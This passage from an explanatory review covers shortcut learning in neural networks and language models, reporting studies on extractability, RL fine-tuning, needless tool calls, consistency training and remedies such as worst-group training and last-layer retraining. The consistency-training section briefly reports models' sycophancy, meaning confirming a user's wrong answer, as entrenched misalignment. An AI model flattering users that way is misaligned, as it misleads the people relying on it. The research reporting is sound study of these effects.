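Informativeness and extractability play similar roles in these classifiers. Zech and colleagues made the hospital more informative about pneumonia, as Blum and colleagues did with language and cities, and in both experiments the results got worse when conditions changed. Kheiri and colleagues' experiment is an even closer parallel, because adding training examples made the network worse. The extra images tied Asterand to one type of cancer, much as extra births tied a city to one language in Blum and colleagues' imbalanced data.

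Gradient starvation applies only partly to learning facts from Greek and English sentences. A model that relies on word overlap already gets most of the relevant pairs right, so they contribute little to learning about word order. By contrast, the language of a sentence isn't enough to identify a person's birthplace, so the loss on a Greek sentence stays high until the model uses the name, and the model still gets a training signal for the fact. A representation shared by both languages could be starved, however, because it would reduce the error little once the model predicts Greek and English sentences well by separate means.

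The classifiers also differ from multilingual models in whether exceptions to the shortcut affect training. MultiNLI contains some pairs that break the overlap rule, and these raise the loss of a model that follows it, but no Greek sentence raises the loss of a model that would fail to answer in English. The large-margin explanation, in which a network keeps the shortcut and memorises its exceptions, therefore fits the classifiers better than it fits multilingual models.

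The language case is also harder to test, because an editor can't remove the language from a sentence the way they can remove "nobody" from a hypothesis while keeping the correct label. Word-by-word translation comes closest, but it keeps the original word order and grammar.

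## Easy cues in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Most language models are pretrained on a large amount of text and then fine-tuned, which means trained further for a particular task. Pretraining changes how easily a network can compute each feature, so some features are already easier to use than others when fine-tuning starts. For example, BERT could probably tell subjects from objects after pretraining, but when it was fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another, it learned to rely on word overlap.

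### What pretraining makes easy

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to predict which feature a fine-tuned model will use. In their tasks, a core feature always determines the label and a spurious feature usually accompanies it. The training data contained as many examples with both features as with neither. The researchers then added exceptions with only the spurious feature and varied their share from 0% to 50%. No training example had only the core feature.

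They measured extractability by description length, using the online code of Voita and Titov, and compared the two features by the ratio

$$\text{relative extractability} = \frac{\text{MDL}(\text{spurious})}{\text{MDL}(\text{core})}$$

where MDL is the description length in bits. A ratio above 1 means that the core feature is easier to extract.

In a first test, a small recurrent network classified sequences of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network made no errors even though only 0.1% of the training examples were exceptions to the link between the 2 and the label. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, the network kept relying on the 2 even with a large share of exceptions. This harder feature had a description length of 398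 kilobits for 200,000 yes-or-no labels, which would take only 200 kilobits to send without a probe. The probes had overfitted the small early blocks of data, so the description-length ratios are better for ranking features than as exact quantities.

In the main test, pretrained models including BERT, T5 and GPT-2 had to recognise grammatical sentences. In one task, the core feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. With "wounds" instead of "wound", the sentence has only the spurious feature, so it is an exception to the shortcut. The test used 20 such pairs of features, each with about 2,000 training sentences.

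For each pair of core and spurious features, Lovering and colleagues recorded the smallest share of exceptions the model needed to perform almost perfectly. This share was smaller when the core feature was easier relative to the spurious one, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the core feature was easier than the spurious one, models used it even without exceptions.

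The compression theory of Marty and colleagues suggests why. The table gives the cost of encoding 2,000 labels from the spurious feature alone:

| Share of exceptions | Bits for 2,000 labels |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 21 |
| 1% | 142 |
| 10% | 752 |
| 50% | 1,377 |

The model uses the core feature instead of the shortcut if describing the core feature takes fewer extra bits than encoding the exceptions to the shortcut. A few exceptions are therefore enough to make a model use subject–verb agreement when it can nearly compute agreement after pretraining.

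BERT and T5 learned every core feature almost perfectly when no spurious feature competed with it. Lovering and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may not lead a model to use a feature that is too hard to extract after pretraining, even if the model can learn it. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that extractability is the cause, because they compared different features rather than varying how hard the same feature was to extract.

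The sentence tests included no sentences with the core feature alone, so a model that required both features would have scored perfectly. The test with number sequences did include such examples, and networks often got them wrong when the core feature was hard to extract. A high score on the sentence tests therefore means that the model no longer relies on the spurious feature by itself, but it may still use that feature together with the core one.

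Fine-tuning can also leave a model's earlier reliance on a feature unchanged. *LEVI* (2024) shows this in a linear model, following a result by Xue and colleagues. If a spurious feature never appears in the fine-tuning data, its input is always zero, so gradient steps leave its weight at the value it had after pretraining. The feature will influence the model's answers again as soon as it reappears. The language feature in Blum and colleagues' models also persisted after it stopped being useful, though it shrank.

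### Reinforcement learning with the same kind of cue

In reinforcement learning, a model receives a numerical reward for each output and becomes more likely to produce outputs that earn high rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) adapted Lovering and colleagues' design to this kind of training. GPT-2 continued the opening of a film review. A positive continuation earned a high reward if the opening had the core feature, and a negative continuation earned one if it did not. In one task, the opening began with a rating out of ten. The core feature was a rating above six, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating.

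The pattern was similar. When training included no exceptions, GPT-2 received higher rewards on openings with only one of the two features if the core feature was relatively easy to extract. In three tasks whose core features were progressively harder to extract, GPT-2 needed training data with 1%, 5% and 50% exceptions to receive a high reward on openings with only the spurious feature.

On openings with only the core feature, however, more exceptions clearly helped only in the ratings task. In most of the other tasks, the model learned not to rely on the spurious feature but did not learn to rely on the core one. In a task based on counting whitespace, a high share of exceptions also made the reward collapse on openings with both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text every time. With 50% exceptions, this is correct for three quarters of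 the openings, because only a quarter call for positive text.

### Needless web searches

A language model that can use tools also has to decide which one to use. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 maths problems, which often call for running Python code. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, whatever tools it had used.

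In each training run, the researchers added one cue to every factual question: a label naming a web index, a "reference" tag, or an instruction to put the final answer inside answer tags. None of these indicates whether a search is necessary. They then tested the model on maths problems with and without the cue:

| Cue | Search rate on DeepMath, without → with cue | Search rate on GSM8K (school maths), without → with cue |
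|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
| "Reference" tag | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |
| Answer-tag instruction | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |

For models trained without cues, adding one at test time changed the search rate by less than 2 percentage points, so the behaviour came from training with cues. An evaluation that checks only final answers could miss it. The web-index label made the model search on 40.1% of the school maths problems, but accuracy was only 1.4 points lower than without the label.

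Cues related to code did not have this effect. Adding a notebook header, the first line of a Python script or a "code" tag to the maths problems did not make the model noticeably more likely to run Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model had learned. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but hardly changed on maths problems. If running Python did not make a correct answer more likely, training would not have reinforced it, with or without a cue.

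The researchers then swapped the cues, putting code cues on the factual questions. The search rate on maths problems rose by at most 3.5 points, even though the cue always accompanied factual questions and the model had learned to search. Easy detection was therefore not enough to make the cue a shortcut. The first line of a script is as conspicuous as a web-index label, but pretraining has presumably connected only the label with searching. This suggests that pretraining makes some features easier to compute and also makes some links between features and actions easier to learn.

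The answer-tag instruction fits this explanation less well, because it doesn't mention searching. Yang and colleagues point out that such instructions are common in systems that retrieve documents. But this instruction was the only cue at the end of the question and the only one that told the model to do something. Either difference could have made it more influential.

The habit also depended on how reliable the cue was. When all questions with the answer-tag instruction were factual, the instruction raised the search rate on DeepMath by 21.7 points. The increase was about 12 points when 90% or 80% of them were factual, and zero at 70%. Each figure comes from a single run of only 30 training steps, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

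Finally, Yang and colleagues changed the reward. Another language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and each unnecessary call reduced the reward by 0.5, so a correct answer after one needless search earned 0.5 instead of 1. The search rate on maths problems fell to at most 0.3%, with or without the cue, and accuracy did not fall. These results cover only maths problems, where searching is almost never useful, so they don't show whether the model still searches when it should.

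### Learning from one's own behaviour

Pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning use a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model's own choices determine which outcomes it learns from. Suppose the model searches with probability $\pi = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ when it sees the cue on a maths problem. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a training step changes $z$ in proportion to

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,(R_{\text{search}} - R_{\text{direct}})$$

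where $R_{\text{search}}$ and $R_{\text{direct}}$ are the average rewards with and without a search. If the search is useless but harmless, the two rewards are equal and nothing corrects the habit. A penalty for needless searches makes the difference negative.

Even a harmful habit can persist if it is strong, because the model rarely tries the alternative. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$, which scales the learning signal, is 0.25 when the model searches half the time and about 0.01 when it searches 99% of the time. This resembles gradient starvation, but there an exception to the shortcut keeps almost its full weight while the network gets it wrong, whereas here the signal can fade even when the model chooses wrongly.

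Yang and colleagues' experiments do not isolate this second effect. In the main runs, the cue never appeared on a maths problem during training, so the model could not learn that the search was unnecessary. This is closer to the language case, where no training sentence penalises a model for failing to recall in English a fact it learned in Greek.

Consistency training trains a model to agree with itself. For example, the model answers each question several times, and the answer it is most confident in becomes the label for further training. Africa and Mani (2026) tested whether this strengthens unwanted behaviour that a model already has in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews. The training data included only positive reviews that mentioned the ambiance and negative reviews that did not, so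 mentioning the ambiance predicted the sentiment perfectly. On reviews that broke this pattern, the models followed the cue 40.3% of the time on average.

Consistency training then had no systematic effect on how much the models relied on the cue. Across seven methods, reliance fell in 86 of 173 runs. The five methods that generate new labels changed it by −3.9 to +2.5 points on average, though individual runs varied much more. The other two train the model to respond the same way to a prompt with and without a biasing cue. The one that matches answers reduced reliance by 13.2 points on average, and the one that matches internal activations increased it by 9.5, but neither result was statistically significant. The entrenchment in the paper's title refers mainly to sycophancy (here, confirming a user's wrong answer), which fell in only 43 of 174 runs.

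One plausible reason for the neutral result is that agreement doesn't distinguish a shortcut from the core feature, since a model can follow either consistently. The reviews used for consistency training also seem to have come from the same filtered set. If so, the cue and the sentiment implied the same label in every review, and even perfect labels would not have penalized reliance on the cue. Reliance did fall in nine of ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, by 25.5 points on average. These runs covered only two closely related models with one random seed each, so they are weak evidence that size matters.

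Some agents also store records of past tasks and retrieve them later. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) argues that this can make a spurious pattern reinforce itself, because the agent acts on a misleading record and then stores the result as new evidence. The study compared agents using four memory systems with agents that had no memory. On household tasks, one system raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 51.9% to 76.3%. It also raised the share of answers that followed a spurious pattern from 7–16% to 33–62%, depending on the type of pattern.

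This comparison gives little evidence of how often memory causes such errors in practice, because the researchers planted the patterns in the memory records, which an agent without memory never saw. Accuracy also often dropped in the steps after an agent retrieved a misleading record. The self-reinforcing loop, in which the agent's own new records make the problem worse, remains plausible, but the study did not test it.

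*Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) shows how strongly a single record can influence an agent's answer. The record linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling the result. The agent recognised that the correct answer to a new problem was 61, but still doubled it and answered 122. The link was in the retrieved text, not in the model's weights, so deleting the record should remove it.

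## What reduces reliance on easy features

The most direct way to reduce a network's reliance on easy features is to change the training data. In Blum and colleagues' experiments, networks transferred facts between languages more easily when each city was equally common in both languages, or when the tokens made the languages harder to tell apart. Other remedies change the training objective, the information the network keeps in its layers, or the network after training.

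### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a rule that fails on 5% of the examples can still look good. Sagawa and colleagues minimise the loss of whichever group currently does worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$, such as waterbirds on land. The algorithm gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and scales each gradient step by the weight of the example's group.

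This objective does little for a network that can memorise its training data, because the loss is then close to zero in every group, including the worst. The method worked much better when the researchers prevented a perfect fit, either with very strong weight decay or by stopping early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new images for Waterbirds and for CelebA, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark and fewer than 1% of the training images showed blond men:

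| Training | Waterbirds, average loss | Waterbirds, worst-group loss | CelebA, average loss | CelebA, worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard weight decay | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With average loss, both restrictions made the worst group worse. A network that can't fit everything gives up the small groups first.

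Small groups are also easier to overfit, so Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss. With $C=2$, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. With strong weight decay, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

A simpler alternative is to sample every group equally often. After tuning, this came close to the worst-group method on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%). On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, below both ordinary training (66.4%) and the worst-group method (77.7%).

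The main drawback of the worst-group method is that someone has to know what the shortcut is and label every training example for it, although the network doesn't need these labels after training. The method also can't help a group with no examples. If no English sentence in the training data mentions Maria's birthplace, there is no English loss for the algorithm to emphasise.

### Penalising confident outputs

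Spectral decoupling, which Pezeshki and colleagues propose in *Gradient Starvation*, needs no group labels in training. It replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's outputs:

$$L=\sum_i \ln(1+e^{-m_i})+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i f(x_i)^2$$

As before, $m_i = y_i f(x_i)$ is the margin. The labels are $+1$ and $-1$, so $f(x_i)^2 = m_i^2$. If the network is flexible enough to set each margin separately, the loss is lowest where

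$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}=\lambda m$$

The left side is the example's weight in the gradient. With $\lambda = 0.1$, every example ends with a margin of about 1.6 and a weight of about 0.16. Under ordinary training, a stronger easy feature raises margins and lowers weights, which leaves little gradient for learning the harder feature. With the penalty, the final weight doesn't depend on any feature's strength. The paper also shows that, with the penalty, each example's weight in a very wide network evolves independently of the others.

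One test of spectral decoupling used coloured digits. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network that recognised every digit correctly would score 75%. On the test images, ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images.

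The network had still learned colour. On blank images that contained only the misleading colour, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network. But its predictions from colour were less confident, so shape could outweigh colour when both were present.

On the CelebA hair task, a modified penalty with four settings to tune raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, compared with 87.8% for worst-group training. For the coloured digits, the researchers tuned the settings on the test environment, which developers can't do if they don't know how conditions will change. The penalty also doesn't identify the right feature, and Lim and colleagues proved that in linear networks it still leaves large clusters with an advantage.

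### Erasing what early layers can predict

Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, try to remove the easy feature from the network. They assume that a simple feature is readable in early layers and that its presence there keeps later layers from learning anything harder. The method alternates between two steps:

1. A small auxiliary network learns to predict the label from one of the main network's intermediate layers. Its gradients do not reach the main network, so it can only use features that are already there. The main network trains as usual in the meantime.
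2. At regular intervals, the method freezes the auxiliary network and adjusts the main network's layers below it until the auxiliary network gives every class the same probability.

The position and size of the sieve's auxiliary network determine how complex the erased features can be. On digits whose colour and shape both predicted the label, an ordinary network scored 57.0% when the researchers randomised the colour, and a network trained with the sieve scored 99.5%. On digits paired with photographs of cars and trucks, the sieve raised accuracy only from 58.1% to 62.4% when the digit was randomised, and lowered it from 100% to 48.9% when the photograph was randomised. The network had therefore stopped using the digit but had learned little about the photographs.

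The results on natural images were better, perhaps because those networks had been pretrained on ImageNet and already had more complex features they could use. In one dataset, every training image shows a human activity in a typical setting, such as climbing on rocks, while the test images show the activities in unusual settings, such as climbing on ice. Accuracy rose from 35.3% to 65.8% even when the method was tuned only on held-out training images, and to 72.1% when it was tuned on some of the test images.

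An easy feature can be the right one to use, as Tiwari and Shenoy acknowledge. When they tuned the method on coloured digits that should be classified by colour, it kept colour and suppressed shape. The validation data therefore partly replace group labels.

### Retraining only the last layer

If a network has learned the core feature but gives it too little weight, retraining only the last layer may be enough. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a network in the ordinary way, discard its last layer and fit a new one on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common. The new layer is a logistic regression with a penalty that removes unhelpful inputs. They fit it separately on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

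One comparison of worst-group accuracy includes Just Train Twice, which uses a first network to find difficult examples and gives them more weight when training a second network. CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic.

| Method | Where it needs group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nowhere | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
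| Just Train Twice | Validation data | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Worst-group training | Training and validation data | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

Retraining one layer does about as well as retraining the whole network with group labels. Better pretraining can have a similar effect, as Rammohan and colleagues found with DINOv2.

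The success of last-layer retraining implies that the earlier layers already distinguished the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by testing networks on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on the usual Waterbirds images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on images with the grey background. When the training set contained no birds on mismatched backgrounds, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. The networks could therefore recognise the birds, but their predictions on ordinary images depended too much on the background.

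These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which probably helped. Without pretraining, when the shortcut was a digit, the core feature was still recoverable if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not with high accuracy if it was a car or truck and the digit always matched the label.

The method also had only a modest effect on the preference for texture. Retraining the last layer of a ResNet50 on repainted ImageNet pictures raised the share of shape-based answers from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them gave 81.4%. Some core features are evidently too weak in the earlier layers for a new last layer to use.

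This is also why the method may not repair knowledge that a model has stored separately by language. Suppose a model represents Maria's birthplace the same way for Greek and English questions, but the language of the question has more influence on the answer. A new last layer, fitted on people whose birthplace appears in both languages, could ignore the language and answer correctly about Maria. But if the model retrieves Athens only from the Greek question, its representation of the English question contains no information about Athens for the last layer to use. Adding English examples about Maria would help only by supplying the missing fact. Large models may fall between these two cases, since they recall some facts once a hint names the source language.

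### Correcting answers one at a time

Some methods adjust a model's answers as it runs, without changing its weights. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested this in *Trajectory-Guided Steering* on a model that reads hospital discharge summaries and answers whether the patient has a given disease. When they changed only the word for the patient's gender, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in about a quarter of cases across 16 diseases, and in 53.5% of cases for hypertension.

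Their method applies the model's output layer to its intermediate layers, which shows how strongly each layer favours "Yes" over "No". Let $m_e$ be this preference at an early layer and $m_l$ the preference at the last one:

- If both favour the same answer and the preference has grown by more than a threshold, the method pushes the output towards that answer.
- If both favour "Yes" but the preference has not grown enough, it pushes towards "No".
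- In all other cases, it leaves the answer alone.

The size of the push is proportional to $m_e$. The method needs neither retraining nor any knowledge of which feature is misleading the model.

It corrected 17.7% of the errors and broke 1.3% of the correct answers. Because correct answers were far more common than errors, it fixed only about two errors for each new one it introduced. The share of answers that changed with the patient's gender fell from 25.1% to 21.5% overall and from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension, but it rose for two of the 16 diseases.

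The effect seems real, because choosing the settings on separate data gave the same conclusions, and pushing every answer by the same amount did more harm than good. The method fixed 19.8% of the errors that depended on gender but only 4.9% of the others, whereas a uniform push towards the correct answer fixed both kinds about equally often. Most of the inconsistency remained, and the tests covered only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on biomedical questions with a fixed set of answers.

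### Better answers with a more visible shortcut

A model that stops following a shortcut may still encode it, and perhaps more clearly than before. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied methods in which a deliberately weak model learns the shortcut and the main model then concentrates on what the weak one gets wrong. One of these methods uses the loss

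$$-(1-p_b)^\gamma\log p_m$$

where $p_b$ and $p_m$ are the probabilities that the weak and the main model give to the correct label. If the weak model is 90% sure of the correct label, the example keeps a tenth of its weight with $\gamma=1$ and a hundredth with $\gamma=2$.

The researchers applied such debiasing methods to BERT and measured how easily a linear probe could detect word overlap between the two sentences. Using the online code of Voita and Titov, they divided the number of bits needed to encode the labels without a probe by the number needed with one. A higher ratio means the feature is easier to extract. After ordinary fine-tuning on MultiNLI, the ratio was 3.2, so encoding 18,542 yes-or-no labels took about 5,800 bits. The most accurate debiased model had a ratio of 4.8, or about 3,900 bits. Yet its accuracy on HANS pairs that break the overlap rule was 75.3%, up from 38.9%.

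Increasing $\gamma$ also made overlap easier to extract. Across seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, the shortcut was usually easier to extract from models that resisted it better, with correlations of up to 0.76. However, the correlation was −0.26 for negation words in MultiNLI, and each correlation is based on only six to eight models. On SNLI, overlap was harder to extract from two debiased models than from the ordinary one, yet the debiased models handled the exceptions better.

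Debiased models usually still encode the easy feature, plausibly because a model has to detect overlap to discount it when it is misleading. The coloured-digit network trained with spectral decoupling also kept colour while relying on it less. The feature sieve, by contrast, made gender harder to read from the upper layers on CelebA as accuracy improved. Because debiasing can succeed while a probe still finds the easy feature, good answers don't show that the feature is gone. A new classifier trained on the same representations may bring the shortcut back.

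### Aligning languages before pretraining

For multilingual models, one option is to connect the languages before the model starts to learn facts. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *PreAlign*, collect the words of an English corpus that occur more than 20 times and have GPT-4 translate each one. A short first stage, of about 500 training steps compared with 24,000 for the main stage, trains the model to represent translations alike. For a word $w$ with translation $w'$, the loss in each layer has the form

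$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(h_w,h_{w'})/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(h_w,h_k)/\tau}}$$

where $h_w$ is the representation of $w$, the sum runs over the words in the batch, and $\tau = 0.1$. The loss is small when a word is much closer to its translation than to other words.

During the main stage, PreAlign replaces 5% of the input words with translations to preserve the alignment. The model may read "Klavier" in an English sentence, but it still has to predict "piano" at that position. This almost eliminates unwanted language switching in the model's output.

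The first test used cloned languages, with 10 billion tokens of English and 100 million of the clone. The models read invented facts in English and then had to pick the true statement out of four in the clone:

| Training | Accuracy in the clone |
|---|---|
| Both languages, no alignment | 26.5% |
| Code-switching only | 30.2% |
| Alignment during pretraining | 26.5% |
| Alignment after pretraining | 28.4% |
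| Alignment before pretraining | 85.7% |
| Alignment before pretraining, plus code-switching | 90.3% |

Guessing would score 25%, so only early alignment made a large difference. Aligning only the most frequent quarter of the words was enough to reach 80.2%. One passage in the paper reports a smaller gain, from 27.7% to 64.6%, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. In real languages, a 1.3-billion-parameter model improved from 45.5% to 72.7% in Arabic and from 44.1% to 73.9% in German, with similar gains in Chinese and Russian.

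Such an alignment may not last. Gaber and colleagues later found that matching tokens in their cloned languages drifted apart even after an identical start, and concluded that initialisation alone is an incomplete solution. PreAlign also found that the similarity between aligned words fell early in pretraining, though code-switching slowed the fall. But most of the benefit of the shared start survived in the cloned languages, so drift weakens the case for early alignment without overturning it.

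Both studies also found that neither code-switching alone nor alignment during pretraining helps much with facts in most settings, although heavy code-switching did work for Gaber and colleagues' clones. Early alignment of real languages has not been tested with their stricter measure. Li and colleagues had several advantages: English dominated the data, the list of aligned words included common names, and the model only had to recognise the true statement.

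Aligning representations does not guarantee transfer. In von Rad and colleagues' models, the better tokenizers produced more similar representations after 2 to 5 billion of the 30 billion training tokens, and this advantage lasted. But the benefit of training on a second language hardly changed.

Aligning a finished model may run into further problems. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) tests the hypothesis that training for alignment and training for a task push the parameters in opposing directions, using models that encode text without generating it. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) reports that its alignment loss gave the best accuracy in 11 of 18 settings but improved results less than steering the model's activations did. This may be because the method calculated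 how to remove language information before training and did not update that calculation as the representations changed.

### When the easy feature should stay

Removing an easy feature can lower accuracy when the feature carries real information. On test data with the same mix of groups as the Waterbirds training set, last-layer retraining lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. That loss is worth accepting only if the mix is likely to change or if errors on the small groups matter more.

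A model needs to know the language of a question to reply in the right language, and sometimes to answer correctly. Someone who asks in Greek who the prime minister is, without naming a country, probably means the prime minister of Greece. Translating the question into English without that context could change the best answer, though translation wouldn't change the answer to a question about where Maria was born.

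Balancing the data so that language doesn't predict the answer would make questions like the one about the prime minister harder. Word-wise translation could do the same by making the language harder to identify. A better aim is for the model to use one representation of Greece and its prime minister in both languages, and to treat the language only as evidence about which country the question concerns. Tests need both kinds of question, because a model that ignored language would do well on the question about Maria and badly on the one about the prime minister.
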